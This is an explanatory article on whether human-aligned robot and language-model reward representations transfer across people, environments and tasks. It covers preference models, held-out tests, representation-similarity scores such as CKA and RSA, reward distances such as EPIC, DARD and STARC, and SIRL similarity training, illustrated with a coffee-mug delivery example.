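# Do human-aligned representations transfer across people, environments and tasks, and how can the transfer be measured?

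## What it means for a learned representation to be shared

A household robot that carries a mug of coffee to a table receives camera images, joint angles and the positions of objects. The person waiting for the coffee judges the delivery only by how high the mug travels above the table, how close it passes to the laptop and how far it tilts. Researchers who study human-aligned representations aim to teach a machine those few aspects once, so that it then needs only a little feedback to learn what each person wants. Researchers also apply this approach to language models, where the input is text and the aspects might be how formal or how long an answer is. The approach saves effort only if what the machine learns from some people, environments and tasks also holds for others.

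The mug example comes from *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on teaching robots through people's judgements of which movements are alike. On some days the robot should keep a favourite mug close to the table so that it won't break if the robot drops it. On others, steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's perception, so the owner prefers the mug to be carried well above the table. A mug that might spill should stay away from the laptop, while a mug holding a single espresso can go right beside it to leave the rest of the table free. The mug's height and its distance from the laptop matter on all of these days, but the owner sometimes wants more of each and sometimes less, and the strength of the preference also varies.

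### A person's wishes as a head on shared features

A feature is one aspect of a situation expressed as a number. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives four for a robot arm carrying coffee: the horizontal distance from the gripper to the laptop, the horizontal distance from the gripper to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. A representation is a function that turns raw input into a smaller set of numbers that later learning builds on. Engineers can write the function by hand, one feature at a time, or train a neural network to produce it. If they train a network, none of the numbers has to correspond to anything a person could name. A representation is human-aligned when the aspects a person uses to judge a situation are easy to recover from it and it contains little else.

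A reward function scores behaviours or answers by how much a given person wants them. The head is the small part of the model, fitted for one person or task, that combines the features into that score. In the simplest case the head is a list of weights. Write φ(x) for the representation of a behaviour x and wₚ for the weights of person p, and the reward is

rₚ(x) = wₚ · φ(x)

that is, each feature times its weight, added up. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, uses this form for users of a language model, with a prompt and a response in place of the robot's path. The weights carry the subscript p and φ does not, which is all that "shared" means here. A head can also be more elaborate: in *SIRL* the reward on top of the representation is a general function with learned parameters.

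People can rarely state their weights, so researchers show them two options and ask which they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which nearly all of this work uses, turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

P(p prefers A to B) = exp(rₚ(A)) / [exp(rₚ(A)) + exp(rₚ(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[rₚ(A) − rₚ(B)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, which moves towards 0 or 100% as the gap between the rewards widens. Fitting a head means finding the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

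An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Path A carries the mug 0.1 metres above the table and 0.2 metres from the laptop, while path B carries it 0.4 metres above the table and 0.6 metres from the laptop. An owner worried about breakage puts a weight of −5 on height and +1 on laptop distance. Path A then scores −0.3 and path B −1.4, so the model predicts that this owner picks A about 75% of the time. For an owner who cares only about the laptop, with weights of 0 and +5, the paths score 1.0 and 3.0, and the model predicts a choice of A about 12% of the time. Both owners share the same features, but their different weights lead to opposite predictions. If the mug stays upright on both paths, the tilt term cancels, and no number of answers to this question will reveal how either owner weighs tilt.

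### Why each person should not start from nothing

The simplest reason to share a representation is that each person then has to answer fewer questions. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) simulates a mug delivery with five features, each of which a person may seek, avoid or ignore. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the person who ignores everything. Learning one reward function from comparisons often takes thousands of them (Hwang et al., 2025). At a thousand answers each, training 242 separate models would take 242,000 answers. Once a model has learned the five features, identifying one of the 242 combinations takes at least eight comparisons, because each gives at most one bit of information and seven can distinguish only 128 cases. Real people need more than eight, since they answer inconsistently and their weights take more than three values, but a shared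 representation should still reduce the answers needed per person from thousands to a few dozen.

A single reward function for everybody fails wherever people disagree. If one user prefers a formal response and another a casual one, a single model scores the two responses about equally and satisfies neither user (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, 2026). In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) note that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, always giving the majority's choice leaves 49% permanently unhappy.

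Learning the features and the weights together from one person's data can also lead a model to learn the wrong features. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. That single demonstration is equally consistent with the person wanting the cup upright or liking curved paths. Physical corrections are ambiguous in the same way. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) observe in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging the robot's arm away from the laptop also changes the distance to the table's edge, the length of the path and the arm's posture. A flexible model can fit the correction using any of these. Such a link between an irrelevant aspect and the right answer, which holds in the training data but breaks elsewhere, is called a spurious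 correlation.

Even careful teachers can give ambiguous demonstrations, because people can attend to only a few aspects of a task at once. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), if the distance to a laptop varies widely across someone's demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have shown it badly, and the demonstrations alone are not enough to tell which.

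*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) proposes that people first give input meant only to teach the representation, such as answers to similarity questions, and that the robot then learns the task using that representation. Barreto and colleagues instead learn common features from the preferences of many people together, which should reduce the influence of any one person's habits. However, pooling preferences does not remove a correlation that is present in everyone's data. If every person in the training data saw the laptop at the left end of the same table, a feature that measures distance from the left end of the table fits all their answers perfectly.

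### New people, new environments, new tasks

The three kinds of transfer differ in what changes and in what stays frozen, meaning that it keeps exactly the values training gave it.

| Transfer to | What changes | What stays frozen | What the machine learns anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new person | Whose wishes count | The representation | The head |
| A new environment | The input: the room, the objects, perhaps the robot's body | The representation and the head | Nothing, or only the part that reads a new body's sensors |
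| A new task | The goal | The representation | A head for the new goal |

For a new person, Barreto and colleagues freeze the features and fit only the weights, using a few comparisons from that person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a shared basis, a small set of reward directions common to all users, which each user's model head weights differently. The same owner on a different day can count as a new person here, since the favourite mug requires new weights on the same features. A move from the laboratory to a home can count as one too, although Bobu and Peng list it under physical constraints, because a broken mug matters much more at home. Their octopus-shaped mug, which the robot has never had to grasp, belongs under new environments.

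A representation that succeeds at one kind of transfer can still fail at another. For example, the representation that measures distance from the left end of the table can transfer across people. In the same kitchen, any number of new owners can answer a few questions and each get a head that predicts their choices well. But if someone moves the laptop to the right, the robot will carry coffee over it for all of them.

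Now suppose the representation measures height, tilt and laptop distance correctly in every kitchen, but contains nothing about the distance from the mug to a person's face. It will transfer to a new house, but not to an owner who minds hot coffee near her face. Asking her more questions will not help, because the features limit which rewards a robot can learn at all. Bobu and colleagues stress in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning* that this holds whether the head is a weighted sum or a neural network.

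Adding face distance would fix that case, but the robot would still be unprepared to load the dishwasher. Tilt is still useful there, with its weight reversed because the mug should now be upside down. But the representation doesn't include the distance between the mug and the wine glass next to it.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes missing features from other faults. A feature set can also track something irrelevant, or track the right thing at the wrong level of generality, such as the distance to laptops when the owner means electronics in general. This last fault can go unnoticed until the robot encounters another kind of device, such as a phone.

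### Held-out tests and what they can reveal

A model overfits when it fits even the accidental features of its training data and does worse on other data. In the extreme case, it memorises the training data. Eldagla and colleagues say that a basis that has memorised its training comparisons describes those comparisons rather than what users prefer. Barreto and colleagues distinguish the training loss, the average error on the answers collected, from the generalisation loss, the expected error over all users and situations. Researchers cannot compute the generalisation loss directly, so they estimate it on held-out data, which they use only for testing.

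Such a test can show transfer only to the kinds of data that researchers keep out of training. Merker and colleagues divide a bank of simulated robot paths into 60% for training, 20% for validation (usually used to choose settings) and 20% for the final test. This kind of split checks whether a learned reward extends to new paths. If the same people and rooms appear in both the training and test data, a high score is not evidence that the reward extends to a new person or room. Barreto and colleagues therefore distinguish intra-user generalisation, to new answers from people already in the training data, from inter-user generalisation, to any user in the population.

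A held-out person's answers are not used to train the representation. Some are still needed to fit that person's head, so the tester must split them into one set that fits the head and another that scores it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* includes this split in its problem definition. Held-out environments and tasks must also be kept out of training. For example, a kitchen is held out only if no training path ran through it.

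For transfer, a representation is overfit if it outperforms alternatives on the people, scenes or tasks it was trained on but loses that advantage on others. A low score for a new person does not by itself show overfitting, because the person's five answers may be too few to fit any head. The tester can check this by fitting a head to the same five answers on a different representation or on the raw input.

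Preference tests measure how well the whole model predicts but give little information about which features its representation contains. To check for a feature, researchers use a linear probe, a linear regression fitted on the frozen representation. In the mug case, they would collect scenes with known laptop distances, fit a weighted sum of the representation's numbers to those distances, and check the fit on scenes left out of the regression. A close fit means that the laptop distance can be recovered from the representation.

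Recovery is restricted to a weighted sum because raw camera images may already contain everything a person cares about, and a complex enough function could extract it given a great many labelled examples. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a feature as easy to recover when a linear map recovers it, and builds this criterion into a formal score of alignment. The restriction also matches what a linear head can do. If some weighted sum u · φ(x) gives the laptop distance, then a person who puts weight c on laptop distance has the head c·u. Inspecting the learned numbers one at a time would miss such a weighted sum. Eldagla and colleagues show that the directions of a shared basis can be mixed in any reversible way without changing any user's reward, as long as the weights undo the mixing.

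A probe tests only for features that somebody thought to list, and researchers cannot inspect a person's representation directly but have to infer it from measurements, as *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes. A good fit does not prove that the representation is free of irrelevant content. In the kitchen where the laptop never moves, a probe for laptop distance will also succeed on a representation that encodes only the distance to the laptop's usual place. The probe can reveal the difference only if the laptop has moved in some of the test scenes.

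## Scores that compare a machine's representation with a person's

A linear probe checks for one feature at a time. To compare how well two representations match a person's, researchers need a single score for each whole representation. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues propose such a score for robots. One part is the error that remains when a linear map turns the numbers in the robot's representation into those in the person's, and the other is a penalty for each number the robot uses.

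### Recovery error and size

The score ψ of a robot representation φ_R against a human representation φ_H is

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σₛ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

Here s is a stretch of events, such as one second of the mug's journey, and the sum runs over all possible stretches. The robot perceives s as observations o_R from its cameras and joints, and the person perceives it as o_H through eyes and ears. The robot computes a list of numbers, φ_R(o_R), from its observations, and the person forms φ_H(o_H), the few aspects by which they judge the scene.

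F is a table of weights. If the robot computes eight numbers and the person judges by height, laptop distance and tilt, F holds 24 weights, and Fᵀφ_R(o_R) estimates the three aspects. The squared double bars mean that we subtract the person's values from the estimates, square the differences and add them up. We use the F with the smallest total error. The minus sign makes a smaller error give a higher score, so the first part is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only if a single F recovers all three aspects in every scene.

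In the second part, dim(φ_R) is how many numbers the robot's representation contains, and λ is the penalty per number, which the designer chooses. Bobu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 when they rescored results from earlier robot experiments. At that value, a raw colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, which holds 921,600 numbers, adds a penalty of about 92 points, while three features add 0.0003. The balance between the two parts also depends on units. Measuring laptop distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared error by 10,000 but doesn't change the penalty. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same units, scenes and λ.

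The penalty is meant to keep out irrelevant content, since a representation with few numbers has less room for it. But the penalty depends only on how many numbers there are, so a robot whose single number is the distance to a lamp gets the same penalty as one whose single number is the distance to the laptop.

Using the formula also requires someone to supply φ_H. Bobu and colleagues suggest asking people to label scenes, but in the rescored experiments they used features that the experimenters had fixed beforehand as the targets. On a real robot arm, features that experts had taught one by one came closer to those targets than the raw input did. The advantage shrank when the features were noisy, as they were when novices taught them in a simulator. (The feature prediction error in *SIRL* is closely related to this measure.) Such results show whether a robot learned the intended features,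 but not whether its owner judges by them.

### Several people and several tasks

The appendix to the same paper extends the formula to several people. Because they may perceive different things, the set of human observations becomes the union of everyone's observations. The robot can then align its representation to the union of everyone's features, align it to each person separately, or start with the union and specialise it afterwards.

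Suppose one owner judges by height and laptop distance, a second by laptop distance and tilt, and a third by laptop distance and the distance to her face. The union of their features has four members. Each feature has its own column of weights in F, so the error for the union is the sum of the errors for the four features. A robot that computes only height, laptop distance and tilt makes no error for the first two owners, and all of the union's error comes from face distance. The union counts each feature once, however many people use it. Averaging separate scores over a household of twenty where only one person minds hot coffee near her face would instead shrink her error to a twentieth and make it easy to overlook.

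The union also has a drawback, because it gives the first owner four features when he needs only two. The extra two can fit his answers by chance, which the size penalty was meant to prevent. Specialising the representation to him afterwards would remove them.

When a robot has several tasks, its observation space is the union of the observation spaces for each task. These spaces are often the same, because many tasks use pictures of the same tabletop. The human representation then has to contain whatever matters for any of the tasks, so for coffee and dishwashing it would include the gap between the mug and the next glass.

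Both extensions start from a list of known people or tasks. If a new owner dislikes the noise of the motor, her feature lies outside the union, and a perfect score on the union doesn't show whether the representation captures it. To test transfer to new people, we have to compute the score against a held-out person's features. Fitting a new F is fair in that test, since a new person gets a new head anyway, but it is not fair when testing a new room, as the next example shows.

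### A lamp beside the laptop

Suppose a person judges by one feature, the distance from the mug to the laptop, but a robot has learned the distance from the mug to a lamp. In the training room, the lamp stands beside the laptop. Over three scenes, the laptop distances are 1, 2 and 3, and so are the lamp distances. The best map between the two multiplies by 1, so the recovery error is 0.

In a new room the lamp stands at the other end of the table. The laptop distances are again 1, 2 and 3, but the lamp distances are 3, 2 and 1. If the tester keeps the old map, the error is

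(3 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 3)² = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8

If the tester refits the map on the new scenes, the best multiplier is (3·1 + 2·2 + 1·3) / (3² + 2² + 1²) = 10/14, or about 0.71. The guesses become 2.14, 1.43 and 0.71, and the error falls to about 6.86. That is still worse than guessing a distance of 2 every time, which would give an error of 2.

The refitted error stays high only because F can multiply and add the robot's numbers but cannot add a constant. Most statistical software includes a constant in a linear regression by default. With one, the refitted map is "4 minus the lamp distance", which gives exactly 1, 2 and 3, so the error is 0. A tester who fits a new probe with a constant in each room would report perfect recovery in both.

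The robot still uses the old map, F, which gives a distance of 3 when the mug is 1 away from the laptop and a distance of 1 when the mug is 3 away. If its owner wants coffee kept away from the laptop, the robot will steer towards the laptop instead. Nobody refits F when the robot is carried into another room, so a test of transfer to new environments should keep F fixed too. A test that refits F shows only whether someone could use the new scenes to work out the laptop distance from the robot's numbers.

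The formula itself does not have this problem, because its sum covers all possible scenes and so includes both rooms under a single F. The problem arises because an experiment can only sample some of those scenes. If the lamp stands beside the laptop in every sampled scene, the score does not distinguish a robot that measures lamp distance from one that measures laptop distance. Even three scenes with the lamp elsewhere would help distinguish them, whereas ten thousand more from the same room would not.

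### Comparing similarities instead of features

Bobu and colleagues' score needs a list of the features in the person's representation. People find it easier to say which things are alike than to list those features, and three common scores use only similarities.

Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience. The researcher picks a set of items, say 50 scenes, and computes the distance between each pair in the machine's representation, which gives a 50-by-50 table. A second table holds the corresponding distances for the person, for example from ratings of how different two scenes seem. Both tables are symmetric, so the researcher keeps only the 1,225 entries above the diagonal of each and computes the correlation between the two sets. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, follows these steps with neurons in place of scenes.

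The score does not depend on which of the machine's numbers carries which information. Rotating or mirroring the representation does not change the distances between scenes, and stretching it evenly does not change the correlation. Irrelevant content does affect the score, because every extra number that varies between scenes changes the distances.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the machine's numbers and the person's numbers for the same scenes. In the linear version, the researcher puts the machine's numbers into a table X and the person's into a table Y, with one row per scene, and subtracts from every column its average. The score is then

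CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars now mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the columns of X vary together with the columns of Y, and the denominator adjusts for how much each table varies by itself. The result lies between 0 and 1. When each side has only one number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. Other versions replace the products with a measure of closeness that fades quickly with distance, so that mainly near neighbours count.

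CKA gives more weight to whatever varies most. Suppose the robot stores the laptop distance exactly, along with an unrelated number that has ten times the spread. A linear map recovers the laptop distance without error, yet CKA is only 0.01. Now suppose the person cares about two unrelated features, one with a tenth of the spread of the other, and the robot stores only the one with the larger spread. CKA is still above 0.99. If the missing feature is the distance between hot coffee and a face, and the training paths rarely came near anyone's face, CKA would barely fall.

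In the lamp example, the lamp distances 3, 2 and 1 differ from one another by the same amounts as the laptop distances 1, 2 and 3. Both scores are therefore perfect in the new room, as a refitted map would be.

| Score | Training room | New room | All six scenes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery error, old map kept | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Recovery error, map refitted | 0 | 6.86 | 7.43 |
| Recovery error, map refitted with a constant | 0 | 0 | 4 |
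| Representational similarity analysis | 1 | 1 | −0.15 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A perfect result is 0 for the errors and 1 for the last two scores. The fault appears in every row when a single comparison includes scenes from both rooms. A scene from the old room and a scene from the new one can have the same lamp distance but quite different laptop distances, and no map or table of similarities can reconcile the two. Researchers who compute one score per room and report the average would miss the fault.

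Odd-one-out accuracy needs the simplest answers from people. A person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. The researcher computes how similar each pair is in the machine's representation and takes the item left out of the most similar pair as the machine's choice. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which the two choices agree, and guessing gives about a third. A hundred items form 161,700 triplets, so people usually judge only a sample.

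Only the order of the three similarities affects the result, so a machine that finds two mugs slightly more alike than a mug and a lamp gets the same credit as one that finds them much more alike. The measure also fails to detect the moved lamp, because with laptop distances of 1, 2 and 5 and lamp distances of 5, 4 and 1, the third scene is the odd one out on either distance. If three quarters of people pick the same item in a triplet, no machine that gives one fixed answer can match more than 75% of the answers to it. The best score any model could reach, given how much people disagree, is called the noise ceiling. An accuracy of 60% is close to the best possible if the ceiling is 65%, but far below it if the ceiling is 95%.

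### Other data, and chance

If a score depends only on the two representations being compared, it should be about the same on different sets of images. Ciernik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, using 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. On each dataset, they computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. Then, for each pair of datasets, they checked whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one were also relatively similar on the other.

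The correlation between models' similarities on one dataset and on another averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. The ordering of model pairs by similarity mostly carried over, although a correlation of 0.756 means that similarities on one dataset account for only 57% of the variation on another. The similarity values themselves did not carry over, and they varied most for pairs of models with middling similarity. Similarities measured on medical images or pictures of aircraft correlated poorly with those on almost every other dataset.

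A model's training objective mattered more than its architecture or size. Similarities were most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. They were least stable between models trained to sort images into categories and models trained to match images with captions. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that features learned for particular categories overfit to them and describe other images badly. Another explanation they offer is that they read the self-supervised models at a layer that may lie further from the final output. All of these comparisons are between machines, so they give no direct evidence on how well a score against human judgements carries over. They are still a good reason to name the images used whenever such a score is quoted.

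A second problem is that unrelated representations do not score 0. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to two causes. The first is width. When there are many numbers per item and few items, some of the numbers line up by chance, and the resulting CKA score grows roughly with the ratio of numbers to items. A robot representation of 500 numbers, compared with one person's ratings of 50 scenes, has a ratio of 10. Recovery error has the same problem, because 500 random numbers per scene are enough to fit the ratings of 50 scenes perfectly. The map, like a probe, therefore needs to be scored on scenes that were not used to fit it.

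The second cause is depth, the number of layers in a neural network. Each layer produces its own representation, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. The best match expected by chance rises with the number of layers compared.

The remedy is to measure chance directly. Gröger and colleagues keep one model's data as they are and shuffle the items of the other, so that the representation of a mug in one model meets that of a bicycle in the other. They recompute the score, and in their tests on artificial data they repeated this 200 times. The value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed becomes the threshold τ. The calibrated score is

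(observed − τ) / (maximum − τ)

or 0 if the observed score lies below τ. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2. If the researcher reports the best match over all layers, each shuffle has to go through the same search.

The correction weakens some of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models of images and models of text represent the world more alike as they become more capable. Over 204 pairs of such models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation hardly changed, at about 0.85, for a score that measures only the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours for each item. Local neighbourhoods therefore do become more similar as capability increases, but there is much less evidence that the overall geometry converges. *What Converges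 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the same calibration for all its measures, including the search over layers.

The chance level for a score depends on how the data are shuffled. *Letting the neural code speak* shuffles whole rows and columns of a similarity table together, 10,000 times, because shuffling single entries would destroy the table's structure and make chance too easy to beat. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails when items come in groups, unless the shuffling takes the groups into account. Robot data nearly always come in groups, because successive moments of one path resemble each other, as do scenes from one kitchen.

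Calibration would show that the lamp example has too few scenes. Three scenes can be paired in only six ways, and two of those give a perfect CKA, so a perfect score would occur by chance a third of the time. With thirty scenes in the training room, the score would correctly be far above chance, because lamp distance and laptop distance are correlated in that room. But shuffling scenes within the room cannot show whether the two distances are correlated elsewhere.

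### Distances between reward functions

Another approach is to compare the rewards that people and machines build on a representation, rather than the representation itself. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance for this called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Here a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′.

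Two reward functions can look very different and still make the same behaviour best. Doubling every reward doesn't change which path is best. Neither does potential shaping, which gives every state a value Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a robot might receive a bonus for moving towards a table and lose it when it moves away. Over a long path the bonuses cancel, except for a term that depends only on where the robot started.

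EPIC removes both kinds of difference. It first replaces each reward function with a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The added averages contain Φ with the opposite sign, so the shaping drops out. The second stage takes a collection of steps, the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards on it. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

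Ignoring the reward's scale works for a robot that only has to choose a path, but it discards information needed when the reward must also predict a person's answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the reward weights of the owner who chose path A 75% of the time raises the predicted probability of that choice to 90%, but the EPIC distance between the original and doubled rewards is 0.

EPIC allows only positive scaling, so it detects a reversed reward, which CKA does not. Suppose the true reward is the distance to the laptop from the point where the mug arrives, and the robot has learned the distance to the lamp instead. The EPIC distance is 0 on the training scenes, but on the three scenes from the new room ρ is −1 and the distance is 1, the largest possible. The result again depends on which steps are in the collection.

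Gleave and colleagues show this dependence with a reward they designed to make the measure fail. In a small simulated maze, the "Mirage" reward equals the true one everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The measured distance between the two rewards was 0.00005 when computed on steps from an expert heading for the goal, and 0.017 on steps from random movement. A mixture of the two reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage did very badly, with a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

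What EPIC promises about behaviour is a limit on regret, meaning the reward a person loses because the robot pursues the learned reward instead of the true one. For a finite number of states and actions, and true reward R,

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

The limit holds for any dynamics, meaning any way that actions lead from one state to the next. K describes how well the collection covers the steps the robot will take. It must be large enough that, for every step, K times the step's frequency in the collection is at least its frequency under the best behaviour for either reward. If the robot in the new environment takes a step that the collection lacks, no K is large enough and the limit is no longer guaranteed.

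The bound is also loose. With 100 states, four actions and evenly spread steps, K can be as large as 40,000. With K that large and γ at 0.99, the bound is 64 million times the product of the distance and ‖R‖. For rewards of about 1 in size, two behaviours can differ by at most about 200 in total reward, so the bound only becomes informative at distances of a few millionths. Its value is in showing that regret must go to zero as the distance does. A large distance need not mean bad behaviour, because in some environments the robot's actions make no difference.

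In practice the distance predicted returns better than the formula suggests. Gleave and colleagues measured how far four learned rewards were from the true reward in one maze, then trained agents on them in another maze with the wall in a different place. Two rewards with distances of 0.036 and 0.069 led to returns of −6.3 and −5.0 in the new maze, about as good as the −6.6 from the true reward. Two with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 led to −22.7 and −29.0. This is evidence of transfer to changed dynamics, but it comes from only four rewards, all learned from simulated feedback. The agent's position and the goal also meant the same in both mazes. A kitchen that looks different on a robot's camera is a harder case, because the inputs to the reward change as well.

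EPIC can give a guarantee for any dynamics because it combines states at random, including pairs that no single step could connect. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that this is a poor way to test a learned reward. A household robot never teleports across a room, so its learned reward for doing so is arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. It still cancels shaping and scale but stays close to steps that can happen.

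On a simulated robot arm, DARD ranked two learned rewards correctly and EPIC did not. A reward learned from preferences led to a return of 32.8, and one fitted directly to reward values led to 82.3. EPIC placed the worse reward slightly nearer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182, while DARD gave 0.064 for the worse and 0.050 for the better. However, DARD assumes the dynamics stay similar after training, and it provides no bound on regret. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward. This happens when a robot arm moves in small steps under a smooth reward, such as the distance to a laptop.

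In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define a family of distances, the Standardised Reward Comparison metrics, which also cancel differences that average out over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a robot slides a mug across a wet table, and the mug stops at spot A half the time and at spot B otherwise. A reward of 2 at A and 0 at B has the same average as a reward of 1 at both, so the two rewards cannot lead to different choices. STARC treats them as equal, then brings the rewards to a common scale and measures the distance between them. With this third adjustment, a distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all possible behaviours identically.

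Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance guarantees low regret in the worst case, and that a large one guarantees high regret for some behaviour. Any other distance with both properties must agree with theirs up to constant factors. EPIC has neither property under their definition of regret, which covers every pair of behaviours, not just the best ones.

These guarantees hold for one set of dynamics. Suppose somebody dries the table, so the mug now always stops at A. Sliding it is then worth 2 under one reward and 1 under the other. If lifting the mug is always worth 1.5, the first reward favours sliding and the second favours lifting, even though their STARC distance on the wet table was 0. If the new environment is known, the tester can recompute the distance with its dynamics. Otherwise, only EPIC gives a guarantee, and only if the coverage condition holds.

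All three distances require a true reward for comparison, which is rarely available for a real person. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers fit a stand-in to a large amount of human data. If the stand-in is within a distance ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. But if all the human data come from rooms where the lamp is beside the laptop, the stand-in may also depend on the distance to the lamp, and ε will look small until the stand-in is tested in rooms where the lamp is somewhere else.

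## Similarity questions about robot movements, tested on a person left out

Recovery error requires someone to list a person's features, and reward distances require the true reward. In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues train a representation without asking people for either. They show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. They train the representation on the answers, then freeze it while the robot learns what each person wants. In a small, direct test of transfer to a new person, they train the representation on nine people's answers and test it on a tenth person's preferences.

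### From judgements of likeness to a representation

Each movement is a trajectory, a sequence of states such as the positions of the arm's joints. Bobu and colleagues ask people to compare trajectories because people are better at relative judgements than at saying whether two things are similar. Suppose the arm carries a mug low and well to the left of a laptop in one trajectory, low and well to the right in another, and high above the laptop in a third. Someone who judges by height and distance from the laptop will pair the first two, even though they look quite different on a screen. That answer is evidence that left and right don't matter, and the person can give it without having decided whether the mug should travel high or low today.

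The main argument for asking similarity questions instead of preference questions is that a person's preferences in one task may not reflect features that matter in another, whereas their similarity judgements should draw on everything they generally pay attention to.

The distance between two trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂ is the squared distance between their representations:

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

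Training uses the triplet loss, a penalty on three trajectories: an anchor A, a trajectory P that should be close to it, and a trajectory N that should be further away:

L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

The loss is 0 when N is further from the anchor than P is by at least the margin α. If α were 0, a network could get a loss of 0 on every answer by giving all trajectories the same numbers.

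A person who pairs two trajectories doesn't say which one is the anchor, so Bobu and colleagues add the loss in both directions, L(P₁, P₂, N) + L(P₂, P₁, N), where P₁ and P₂ are the chosen pair. To see why both are needed, suppose, with invented numbers, that the representation is a single number, with P₁ at 0, P₂ at 2 and N at 3, and that α is 1. The squared distance from P₁ is 4 to P₂ and 9 to N, so the loss with P₁ as the anchor is 0. The squared distance from P₂ is 4 to P₁ and 1 to N, so the loss with P₂ as the anchor is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. P₂ is closer to N than to P₁, and only the second loss penalizes this. Moving P₂ to 1 brings both losses to 0.

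Once the representation is trained, the robot fits a separate head for each person to that person's preference answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. In *SIRL*, the head is a neural network with two hidden layers rather than a weighted sum.

### Simulated people with four features

Bobu and colleagues first used simulated people, whose features and rewards they knew exactly. One environment, GridRobot, is a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop. Each trajectory has 19 input numbers, two coordinates for each of nine positions and an angle at the end. The four true features are the distances to the three objects and the size of the angle. The other environment, JacoRobot, simulates a seven-joint arm at a table with a laptop and a person. Each trajectory has 21 states of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 numbers in all. The true features are height, tilt, distance to the laptop and distance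 to the person, with the same distance counted as smaller in front of the person than at their side.

The simulated person answers a similarity question by computing the four features for each trajectory and choosing the pair whose features are closest. For a preference question, the simulated person picks the trajectory with the higher reward, which is a weighted sum of the same four features. All the simulated people use the same features and differ only in their weights.

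Bobu and colleagues mainly evaluate the representation by its feature prediction error, the mean squared error of a linear probe that predicts the true features from it. They fit the probe on 80% of a set of labelled trajectories and compute the error on the other 20%.

Test preference accuracy measures whether the representation helps with the robot's eventual task. For each of 20 randomly chosen test rewards, the researchers fit a new head to between 10 and 190 preference answers. The accuracy is the share of held-out trajectory pairs in which the model correctly predicts the preferred trajectory, averaged over the 20 rewards. Random guessing would score 50%.

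SIRL had four kinds of rival:

| Name | How the representation is trained |
|---|---|
| VAE | A variational autoencoder compresses trajectories and reconstructs them, with no human answers |
| MultiPref | Preference answers from 10 or 50 simulated people, whose reward models share their first layers |
| SinglePref | Preference answers from one idealised person who weighs all four features equally |
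| Random | No training: the network keeps its random starting values |

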